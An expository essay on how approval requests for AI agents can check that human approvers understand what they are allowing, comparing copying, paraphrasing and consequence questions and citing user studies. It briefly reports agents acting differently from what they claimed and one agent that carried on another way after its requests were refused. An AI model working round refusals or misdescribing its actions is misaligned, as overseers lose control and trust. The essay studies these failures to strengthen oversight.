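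People who work with agents do care about that. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners, and 69.2% said they were less likely to allow a deletion than other actions, while 67.3% said they were less likely to allow a request that didn't fit the task. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 software developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), and 51% stepped in because it had changed more than they requested. A risky or destructive command was a reason for 34%, but such commands may be rarer, so the lower figure doesn't mean that developers worry about them less.

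### One request, three checks

If the manager has to copy the first sentence of the request, they type "Delete old customer records from shop-live" and the software accepts it, but they still believe that only closed accounts will be deleted.

If the approver has to explain the request in their own words, they might write, "It's getting rid of the people who've closed their accounts." Anyone who has read the agent's definition of "old" can see the mistake.

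A consequence question might be, "Amira bought a fridge in November 2023, with a five-year warranty, and hasn't ordered since. It breaks down next month. What will you find when you look her up?" The right answer is "nothing", because her record and warranty will be gone and the backups will have expired. A manager who thinks Amira's record will be kept because her account is still open will get this wrong.

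The table shows which mistakes each check would probably expose. These are predictions from how the checks work, not experimental results.

| The manager's mistake | Copying | Paraphrase | Consequence questions |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Overlooks that this is the live database | Probably, if they type its name | Only if they mention the database | Yes, if they have to say what shoppers will notice |
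| Reads 18,400 as 1,840 | Probably, if they type the number | Only if they mention the number | Yes, if they have to say what share of customers will go |
| Thinks "old" means closed accounts | No | Probably | Yes, if a question is about an open account |
| Forgets about the warranties | No | Perhaps, though people also leave things out of a summary on purpose | Yes, if a question is about a warranty |
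| Thinks the agent will email the customers first | No | Yes, if they mention it | Only if the question writer thought of it |
| Doesn't know that phone orders never reach the order dates | No | No | Only if the question writer knew |
| Understands everything and approves anyway | No | No | No |

The row about phone orders describes a fault in the request. If the database records only website orders, someone who orders by phone every month looks like a customer who left years ago. The manager could copy the request exactly, explain it and answer every question about it correctly, and still approve deleting the records of regular customers.

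### Copying the target

Deleting records from the wrong database can be as bad as deleting the wrong records. Approvers who have to type the database's name must at least look at it, which they may not do otherwise. Only 31.8% of Salerno's respondents said they check which file a request names. If a wrong target is one of the most likely serious mistakes, a few seconds of typing seems worthwhile.

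But this argument works better for people who choose the target themselves, like a GitHub user who types a repository's name from memory. Our manager never mentioned a database. The agent picked shop-live, so if the manager copies that name from the request, the software only compares the agent's choice with itself.

One answer is, before showing the request, to ask the manager which database the agent should change. If they choose shop-test and the request names the other database, the mismatch is obvious. A manager who has never heard of either database can't answer that question, but they could still say whether the change should affect the public website.

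Asking first is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts people before they automatically accept an AI's output. Some of these features make people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*'s (2026) summary of earlier research, such features have reduced people's bias towards accepting AI recommendations more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But in a 373-person experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three different forcing functions failed to reduce the bias.

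Copying also makes people pause, and a pause can help by itself. In *When Friction Helps*, Chen, Lougaris and colleagues (2026) had people play Connect Four against a computer, using software that recorded each move on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are meant to be permanent. Players had to confirm every move in a pop-up window in one version, while moves went through immediately in the other.

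The best evidence comes from 39 players who tried both versions in a balanced order. They won 21.2% of their games with the confirmation step and 9.5% without it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Yet the 109 players in the whole experiment thought, on average, that they played better without confirmation, and they found the game less frustrating that way.

Players sometimes cancelled a move at the confirmation step and chose another. In 66 such cases, the new move was better 30 times, equally good 21 times and worse 15 times.

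These players were reconsidering their own moves, on a board they could see, in a game with simple rules, so they didn't have to work out what somebody else was proposing. A manager who mistakenly believes that "old" means closed accounts can still approve the deletion after a long pause.

### Paraphrasing the request

Nobody can list every way of misreading a request. The manager might think that the agent will email customers first, or that "delete" means moving records to an archive. People who explain a request in their own words may mention such a mistaken belief without being asked about it, as the young people in Grisso's research did with the Miranda warnings. This makes paraphrase attractive when a request is unfamiliar and a mistake would be serious.

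People can paraphrase a request without explaining the difficult part. "It'll wipe the old customer records from the live site" is accurate and slightly reworded, but it doesn't show what the manager thinks "old" means. A manager in a hurry could also paste the request into a chatbot and submit its answer.

*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) suggests a remedy in its rules for a chatbot that probes physics students' understanding. If an answer looks pasted or sounds like a textbook, the chatbot asks the student to restate it without physics terms. It does this at most twice in a conversation and never accuses the student of cheating. The reasoning is that students who borrowed an answer will struggle to explain it in everyday language.

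The manager could likewise have to explain the request without using "old", "customer", "record" or "delete". Someone who has misread it might write, "Everyone who's closed their account disappears for good", while someone who has understood it might write, "Anyone who hasn't bought anything since the start of 2024 disappears, along with their receipts and guarantees." A chatbot could follow the same rule, so the rule is better at preventing lazy echoing than machine-written answers. It also favours people with a good vocabulary, and an approver working in a second language may struggle even if they understand the request.

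Omissions are harder to interpret. If the manager doesn't mention warranties, they may have missed them or may have thought them too obvious to include. Someone who knows what the action will do has to ask. A short conversation with a colleague is a reasonable precaution for one large deletion a month, but a programmer who receives dozens of requests a day would soon stop writing thoughtful answers.

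### Asking about consequences

The manager has to judge what will happen if the agent goes ahead, so it makes sense to test whether they know. A good question about Amira's fridge is hard to answer without working out what will happen to her record. The answer is also much quicker to mark than a paraphrase.

A question can also act as a warning. A manager who hadn't thought about warranties may start to when they read about Amira. This would spoil the measurement in an exam, but it helps here because the manager can still refuse the action. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people judged better when an AI's assessment came as a question than when it came with a causal explanation or when they got no feedback.

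The main weakness of comprehension questions is that they catch only the mistakes their author foresaw. A manager who wrongly believes that the agent will email customers first could still answer the question about Amira correctly, and may feel more confident as a result. The weakness is less serious for common actions, where mistakes are easier to foresee. With most deletions, people are likely to misunderstand which items will be deleted, what else will be deleted with them, and whether they can recover anything. A designer can also collect paraphrases from a few approvers and turn their mistakes into questions, as Grisso's team did.

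For less predictable actions, an AI can write the questions. *pr quiz*, a tool for GitHub, generates multiple-choice questions from a proposed change to a program's code and gives people three attempts by default. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes a similar tool, whose developer wanted to catch programmers who had never understood the code they were about to add. These tools save people from writing new questions for every request, but the questions can't cover information the AI doesn't have. If nothing it can see mentions phone orders, for example, its questions won't cover them.

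The approver has the same problem, because nobody can work out what will happen to Amira's warranty from a request that reads only "Delete old customer records". In their experiment, Hossain and colleagues showed four groups of 20 volunteers different amounts of information.

| What the volunteers saw | Rule-breaking requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
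| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Adding a sentence that stated the combined effect seemed to help further, but after adjustment that difference could have been due to chance. The sentence made no difference for requests whose harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where both groups with the full facts approved 7 out of 30. If many approvers get a consequence question wrong, the designer should first check whether the request gives them what they need to answer it.

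Simply prompting people to think may not achieve much. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. An AI had already produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

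Before any statistical adjustment, people who looked for assumptions did best. They gave more accurate feedback than those who answered the what-if question, and they accepted flawed work less often. But they weren't reliably better than people who were asked no questions and just clicked "Proceed". When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the result reversed, and the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the group with no questions.

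Ghosh and colleagues still recommend asking about assumptions. But because two analyses of the experiment point in opposite directions, designers have little reason to expect a benefit from either kind of question based on its results. People rated answering both kinds as the most helpful, although it didn't make them reliably more accurate.

The experiment tests consequence questions only indirectly, because its prompts had no right or wrong answers. Someone who badly misunderstood a plan could answer and move on without learning of their mistake. The what-if question also asked about a change to the plan, whereas an approver needs to know what will happen if the agent follows the plan as proposed. Still, a prompt can help someone who takes it seriously. In separate interviews, one participant who had been unsure where to start looked for assumptions and realised that the AI had relied on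 information missing from the task.

### Where the comparison with medicine weakens

Most of the evidence on comprehension checks comes from patients, whose position differs from an approver's in ways that affect the choice of check.

A patient usually carries out the instruction themselves, so they need to know how many tablets to take and when. If they get confused later, they can ring the pharmacy before taking any more. The agent will delete the record itself, perhaps within seconds, so the manager needs to know whether the deletion should happen rather than how to do it.

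The patient's information also comes from an expert. A doctor can make a mistake, but a clinician who runs a teach-back can normally assume the original instruction is correct and judge the patient's answer against it. An agent deserves less trust. In Salerno's survey, 62.6% of respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, and one interviewee had approved an action but the agent did something different from what they expected. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), a study of how people decide on agents' requests for data, warned participants with every request that the agent might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

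This changes what should happen after a wrong answer. A manager who says that the agent will remove closed accounts has misread the request, but has correctly described what they wanted. A clinician would explain again until the patient could restate the instruction correctly, but doing that here could persuade the manager to accept the agent's mistake. The manager needs to find out what the agent means by "old", and then the agent needs a better instruction.

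Refusing may not be enough to correct the agent. After one of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected their refusals. So the manager should give a reason, such as "Delete only people who have closed their accounts." Otherwise the agent might look for another way to delete the same 18,400 customers.

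An approver can also question the agent. The same interviewee asks agents to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion personally. Asking for a reason might reveal the agent's definition of "old", but the answer could rest on the same faulty order dates as the request.

Finally, patients mostly take risks with their own health, whereas the manager is taking a risk with Amira's warranty. A comprehension check wouldn't stop a manager who understood exactly what she stands to lose and decided that a tidier database was worth it.

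### Understanding the request and still allowing it

Studies of agent permissions suggest that clear wording often isn't enough to make people refuse an unnecessary action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, all the participants saw the same plain-language descriptions of a simulated assistant's 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One of the seven was to permanently delete an old work timesheet. Of the 34 people who had to approve every action, 12 (35%) allowed the deletion, as did 16 of 44 (36%) in a group where an AI model screened the actions first.

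A third group had set standing rules in advance, and most had chosen to have the assistant ask them about deletions. When it asked about the timesheet, 17 of 29 (59%) said yes. Members of this group also had to decide on 56 unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

The experiment doesn't show why. Some people may have skimmed the description, while others may have changed their minds when they saw a particular case. Participants also had no real timesheet to lose, and not every unrequested action was harmful. At least 84% of each group let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that many travellers would appreciate. Still, if a third or more of people would allow a permanent deletion after reading a plain description of it, checking whether they can repeat or explain that description may not change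 many decisions. They may also need to say why the task requires the action.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew the dangers didn't approve actions more carefully either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long the developers had used agents. Developers who approve actions casually may see more go wrong, and knowing about problems probably doesn't make people careless.

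Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, not much less than the 67% among other developers. But developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without close review. These are self-reports, and people who inspect diffs may be more careful in general. Wu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. A list of the first twenty customers an agent will delete might give the manager something concrete to check too.

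### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have compared copying, paraphrasing and consequence questions on the same approval requests. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared copying with other ways of drawing attention, and Ghosh and colleagues compared two kinds of question but did not mark the answers. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with comprehension quizzes, but it varied the effort required, not whether people copied, explained or answered questions. About 85% of participants said they had understood, with only modest differences between groups. Participants tended to find the process more burdensome when they had to spend time on the text and retake the quiz.

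To compare the three checks directly, researchers would randomly assign each approver to one of them and give all the approvers a mixture of sound and flawed requests. Some flawed requests should name the wrong target, some should use a word people tend to misread, and some should contain a mistake by the agent. The researchers would count wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and time each decision. They would also need one group with an ordinary "Allow" button and another that had to wait as long as the checks take. Without the waiting group, they couldn't tell whether a check had helped people understand or had only slowed them down.

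## Building the check into an approval request

Companies already sell agents, so designers have to build their checks without waiting for that experiment. Suppose a bookkeeper at a small publisher uses an agent to pay suppliers, and the agent sends this request:

> I'd like to pay Halden Print $4,800 for the April print run. Do you want to allow this?

But the order the agent has prepared for the bank sends Halden Print $4,800 on the first of every month, starting on 1 April, until somebody cancels it.

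### Describing the action that will run

If the designer bases a question on the agent's message, it might be "How much will Halden Print receive?", with $4,800 as the right answer. The bookkeeper would answer correctly and the monthly payments would begin. A question based on the order could be "How much will Halden Print have received by the end of June?" A bookkeeper who expects a single payment will answer $4,800, but the correct answer is $14,400.

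This can happen even if the agent is honest, because it may have chosen the wrong option on the bank's form and then described the one it meant to choose.

Hossain and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the text of their approval screen from a separate recorder, which logged the exact details of each action without using the agent's description. The screen quoted the user's original restriction word for word, so that people didn't have to remember it. They linked each statement about the effect to the recorded events behind it, and their design called for marking any gaps in the evidence. If the record doesn't show whether the bank can recall a payment, the designer should state that in the request and not ask a question about it.

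A recorder can still miss things. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind their screen on 120 rule-breaking actions, it recognised 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. They warn that people may trust a confident summary that is wrong, and recommend putting deliberate errors in summaries to test whether reviewers notice them.

European payment law has a similar rule about what people see before they approve. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, covers the extra identity check required for many online payments. Under article 5, the provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code that authorises the payment works only for that amount and payee, and changing either invalidates the code. The provider must also protect the displayed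 information from tampering at every stage.

An approval given to an agent can work the same way. If the bookkeeper approves $4,800 to Halden Print and the agent then changes the account number, the approval should lapse and the bookkeeper should get a new request.

Amount and payee aren't enough for every action, though. The bookkeeper could be right about both and still not know that the payment repeats, so the designer has to decide which facts matter for each type of action. For a batch of payments, article 5 ties the code to the total and the payees, but an approver who sees only those could miss one invoice that is ten times its usual size. Listing the largest and most unusual payments first would help.

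The European rule also stops at making the payer aware. It doesn't require the provider to find out whether the payer has understood.

### Who writes the questions

For common actions, a person can write the question once and software can fill in the details. "How much will [payee] have received by [date]?" works for any standing order, and the software can calculate the answer from the order. A company might need only a few such templates for payments, deletions, messages and access changes.

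An AI model can help with unusual actions, which are harder to cover with templates. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) used a model to question 54 computer science students about their code. Each student built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that offered only generic snippets, and then answered up to 12 questions about it.

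Balepur and colleagues avoided relying on the AI for the right answers where they could. For questions about what the program contained, they took the right answers from the student's code and had the AI write only the wrong options. For questions about what the code did, they wrote templates, a professional web developer reviewed them, and the AI filled them in. To see whether the wording gave answers away, the researchers had two students answer 12 of the questions about the program's contents without seeing the code. The two got 38% right, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

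Students who had used the agent scored much lower overall than those who had used the chatbot, but the difference wasn't clear on questions about how the website would change if a piece of its code changed. Those questions showed the relevant code, so students may have been able to work out the answers on the spot. That would be welcome in an approval request, where the aim is to get the approver to work out the effect before deciding.

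Other evidence on machine-written questions is mixed. In *VibeJam* (2026), an earlier pilot by the same team, an AI wrote 27 questions about websites that users had built with an agent, and a manual review found no factual errors. That is encouraging, but a model that got one question in ten wrong would have about a 6% chance of writing 27 without an error. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found that machine-written reading questions for Portuguese primary pupils were about as difficult as human-written ones and separated stronger readers from weaker ones equally well.

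University teachers had worse results in *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), where they typically had to generate at least 15 questions on data science to get five good ones. The rejected questions included some that hinted at the answer, had obviously wrong options or contained mistakes. Newer models may do better, but writing a good question about a lecture also requires judging what was important in it, whereas anyone can check whether a website contains a particular button.

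A second AI may not reliably weed out bad questions. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), AI judges rated machine-written questions slightly above real questions, carefully vetted by people, from the SAT, an American college admissions test. The judges weren't told where the questions came from, so the ratings may simply reflect a bias toward the way AI models write. A person should try out the questions, at least for the actions with the most serious consequences.

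Another way to make sure an AI's questions can be checked is to link each answer to a source. An engineer at the software company Mergify, who was new to its code, had an AI write a quiz in which every answer pointed to one of the company's automated tests, so that anyone who doubted an answer could look it up. A quiz like this can't cover behaviour that nobody has written a test for. For the bookkeeper, the equivalent would be a link from the $14,400 to the line in the order containing "monthly".

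### Quizzes on code changes

Programmers usually submit a change to their team as a pull request, and merging it adds the change to the shared code. The two quiz tools from the last section both present questions before the merge, but they differ in who gets the questions and when.

| | Commit Comprehension Gate | PR Quiz |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Who answers | The person who submitted the change | The reviewer who has just approved it |
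| Which changes | Every pull request | By default, those that alter at least 100 lines |
| Attempts | Unlimited | Three by default |
| New questions | When the submitter changes the code | Not specified |

*I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* estimates that the AI in Commit Comprehension Gate costs 5 to 10 cents per pull request. The programmer's time costs far more. A programmer who guesses will also pass eventually, because the gate allows unlimited attempts at the same three questions.

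*pr quiz* limits the attempts and gives people ten minutes by default. Its 100-line threshold spares them a quiz on every small correction, but length is a poor guide to danger, since a one-line change can switch off a password check and a 500-line change may only add translations. For approval requests, it makes more sense to decide when to check understanding by how much damage an action could do. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), whose proposals are untested, suggests this for software changes. The person responsible would have to state a change's expected effect before deploying it if the damage it could do is above a set threshold.

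Some programmers prefer paraphrase to quizzes, although someone then has to judge the paraphrase. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which collected practitioners' views on losing track of their own code, includes the advice that, before merging a change, you state in your own words what it does and why you chose that approach.

### Marking answers in the approver's own words

Marking a number, a date or a choice between options takes no judgement, which is a good reason to prefer questions with such answers. When the approver has to explain something, an AI can mark the explanation in seconds, and studies of short-answer marking suggest that its marks will often match a person's.

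In *Watson & Holmes* (2026), an AI marked free-text solutions to detective cases and gave the same mark as a human 87.4% of the time, while two humans agreed 88.6% of the time. Agreement was nearly perfect in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), where two people checked an AI's marking of 400 short answers. But AI models wrote those answers, and the model that did the marking wrote half of them. A hurried approver is likely to write messier answers.

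*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) used answers closer to the language of approval requests. Four AI models marked 1,200 exam answers in which students wrote commands for controlling a computer. Three instructors had already marked the answers, and their agreement with each other was 0.949, where 1 is perfect. The best model's agreement with the instructors was 0.888. Its marks differed from theirs by an average of 0.10 on questions worth between 0.25 and 1.25, compared with 0.028 between instructors.

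All four models did better with the instructors' marking guide, which listed acceptable alternatives and common mistakes. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues concluded that a good guide matters more than the choice of model, and that models are less reliable on complex questions. However, the best model's agreement fell only slightly, from 0.894 on the simplest questions to 0.883 on the most advanced.

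The models repeatedly marked down valid answers because a file name differed from the model solution's, even when the student had created that file in an earlier question. A bookkeeper who is approving a request and writes "the printers" instead of "Halden Print" could fail for the same reason, so the marking guide should include the names people in the company use.

Passing a half-right answer is a more dangerous mistake. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, tested 17 small models on students' science answers. On the hardest fifth of one set, even the most robust model they examined chose the right label only 16.6% of the time. That figure overstates the models' weakness, because Cong and colleagues judged difficulty partly by how often the models failed. Still, the models often marked difficult,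 partly correct answers as fully correct. "We're paying Halden Print $4,800" is partly correct, but it leaves out the crucial word "monthly". The marking guide should therefore list the facts that an answer must include, and the software should ask about any that are missing.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so results from one setting may not carry over to another. Before relying on an AI marker, a company should have two people mark a few hundred of its own approvers' answers, then count how many wrong answers the AI would have passed.

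### When another AI answers for the approver

An approver can ask an AI for help in understanding a request. This is useful if the approver then makes up their own mind, though an explanation from the agent that made the request may repeat any mistake the agent made. If the approver instead passes the comprehension question to a chatbot and submits its answer, a correct answer shows only that the chatbot could read the request.

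If that is good enough for a type of action, the company might as well have software review those actions openly, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for many routine actions. This saves the person time, and nobody later mistakes the chatbot's answer for a human decision.

Commit Comprehension Gate accepts answers only from the account of the person who submitted the change. This stops a colleague from answering and makes it clear who is responsible, but it can't show who worked out the answer.

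A better remedy is to ask beforehand what the approver wants, as with the manager's choice of database, because a chatbot has no information about that. The software could display the question "How many payments do you want to make to Halden Print?" The bookkeeper types "one", which is quicker than consulting a chatbot, and the software flags a mismatch because the order has no end date. The question doesn't test whether the bookkeeper understands the order.

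### After a wrong answer

Suppose the bookkeeper says that Halden Print will have received $4,800 by the end of June. The software should explain how the order differs from that answer: "This order repeats every month. Halden Print would have received $14,400 by then. Is that what you want?" If it only replied "Incorrect, try again", the bookkeeper would learn almost nothing and might start guessing.

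If the bookkeeper says no, the check has worked. The order stops, and the agent gets a corrected instruction to make one payment.

If the bookkeeper says yes, perhaps because the publisher prints a magazine every month, they should get a different question on the same point, such as "You change printers in September and forget about this order. What happens on 1 October?" The answer is that another $4,800 goes to Halden Print, which somebody who has only memorised "$14,400" can't work out.

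After a second wrong answer, the request should go to another person who knows about this kind of action. That person should look at the order before hearing the bookkeeper's explanation, or they may adopt the same misunderstanding. The software can show them the wrong answers afterwards.

If nobody suitable is available, the action should normally wait, and silence should never count as approval. But waiting can also do harm. The printer may refuse to start work until the money arrives, or an agent may be asking to shut down a server that is leaking data. For urgent actions like these, the designer should plan a smaller step in advance. The bookkeeper could approve a single payment now and leave the monthly order for later, and the manager could have the old customer records archived instead of deleted.

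An automated check sometimes marks a correct answer wrong, so approvers need a way to dispute the mark with a person, especially if they answered in a second language. The company should also keep and read the wrong answers, because a mistake that many approvers share may come from the wording of the request.

### When to ask

A check takes time on every request but helps only when something is wrong. The numbers in this example are invented. A check takes 45 seconds of an approver's time, which costs $1 at $80 an hour. Approvers stop 40% of wrong actions without the check and 70% with it. Each wrong action that goes through costs $2,000.

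For each wrong request, the check then saves an average of $600, which is 30% of $2,000. It pays for itself if more than one request in 600 is wrong:

break-even share = cost of one check ÷ (extra share of wrong actions stopped × loss from each)

= $1 ÷ (0.30 × $2,000) = 1/600

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the invented figures | The check pays if more than this share of requests is wrong |
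| :--- | ---: |
| No change | 1 in 600 |
| A wrong action costs $50, because somebody can easily undo it | 1 in 15 |
| A wrong action costs $100,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| The check stops only 5 percentage points more wrong actions | 1 in 100 |
| The check takes three minutes | 1 in 150 |
| The check also blocks 2% of sound requests, at a cost of $20 each | About 1 in 430 |

The size of the loss makes the biggest difference here, because it can range from a few dollars to a company's entire customer database. A single average would hide this range, so the calculation should be done separately for each type of action. Huang and Zhou, who sort actions by how reversible and damaging they are, warn that very fine categories become a burden to maintain. Four or five types are probably enough to start with.

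Blocking sound requests can cost more than the time spent on the check. Compared with a short description, Hossain and colleagues' full screen cut wrong approvals by 31 percentage points but added 17 seconds to the median decision. It also reduced legitimate approvals by about 6 points, though that drop may be due to chance. At the invented prices above, the extra time would cost 38 cents per request and the lost approvals $1.17, so the screen would break even if about one request in 400 was wrong. The study tested a better display rather than a comprehension check, which might do better or worse.

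Companies seldom know what share of their requests are wrong, but they can estimate it by auditing a random sample of past approvals. The sample may need to be large. If auditors find nothing wrong in 1,800 approvals, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 600.

The calculation also assumes that the check works equally well every time, which is unlikely if people see it all day. A 45-second question would take nine hours if asked for all 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, but just over two minutes if asked only for the three left after automatic review.

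*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer AI screening as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control it. Asking a few careful questions about the most damaging actions would be a useful middle option.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests other signs that a check might be worthwhile, including a very large change, weak evidence that the change works, and a reviewer who keeps accepting one agent's work. These signs are reasons to try a check, but they don't prove that the reviewer was careless.

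In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work, but one said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. The researchers then built a model to determine when the agent should pause for a check. It weighs the time each check takes against the time people would spend finding a mistake, correcting it and having the agent redo the work.

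They tested it with 48 people. Pausing at the chosen points cut the average time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The model minimises time, so it suits mistakes that an agent can fix by redoing the work. If a payment can't be recalled, the check has to come before it, even if the model would place the check later.

### Finding out whether the check works

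The most direct test is to plant wrong requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. The software must never carry out a planted request, whatever the approver answers, and should tell the approver straight afterwards that it was planted. Good planted requests copy mistakes that the company's agents have made, such as setting up a repeating payment when the user wanted a single one.

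Staff should know that planted requests exist but not when to expect them, because approvers who know when a test is coming will read more carefully than usual. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the researchers guarded against the same effect by first telling programmers that the study was about code quality and efficiency. They later showed the programmers the code again with deliberate changes in it.

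Planted requests should be rare as well. Hossain and colleagues caution that people who seldom see a bad request may behave differently from their volunteers, who saw many. But results then build up slowly. If approvers refuse 14 of 20 planted requests, the true refusal rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. With 140 refusals out of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. A small company may have to combine several months of results to get a useful estimate.

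The refusal rate for planted requests means little without the rate for sound ones, because an approver can refuse every planted request by refusing everything. It also helps to compare each approver's decision on a planted request with their answer to the question, before any correction.

| | Would have refused | Would have approved |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Right answer | They probably saw the problem | They understood and didn't mind, or the question missed the problem |
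| Wrong answer | They were cautious, or had another reason | They probably misunderstood, and the check caught it |

If most of the bad approvals come from people who answered the check question correctly, better explanations won't help much. The company may need a different question, a clearer rule about what people may approve, or a second approver.

Answer times can reveal guessing. If a careful colleague needs ten seconds to read a question, an answer after two seconds probably wasn't based on reading it. Long times are harder to interpret, since the approver may have been thinking, asking someone or doing something else. If answer times fall steadily over several weeks, people could be getting better at the task or they could have stopped reading, and their answers to the planted requests will show which.

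Software can measure how many words in a written explanation come straight from the request. The count should exclude names and amounts, because a good answer has to repeat them. If the overlap keeps rising, people are probably copying, and a question about a particular case would be a better check.

Approvers' opinions are a poor way to judge the check. Balepur and colleagues' students recognised that they understood less of their code when they used the agent, but still preferred the agent for new tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that teams who judge a check by satisfaction scores will tend to remove the interruption that makes it work. It also warns that a change in the overall acceptance rate could mean better judgement or that one group got annoyed and left. A company should also track whether people are avoiding the check. If requests fall by half in the month after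 the check is introduced, while the agents do as much work as before, the drop has some cause other than better judgement.

To measure what the question adds, the company can show it with a random half of the planted requests and use an ordinary approval button for the rest. If people refuse just as many requests without the question, the company should change it or drop it.
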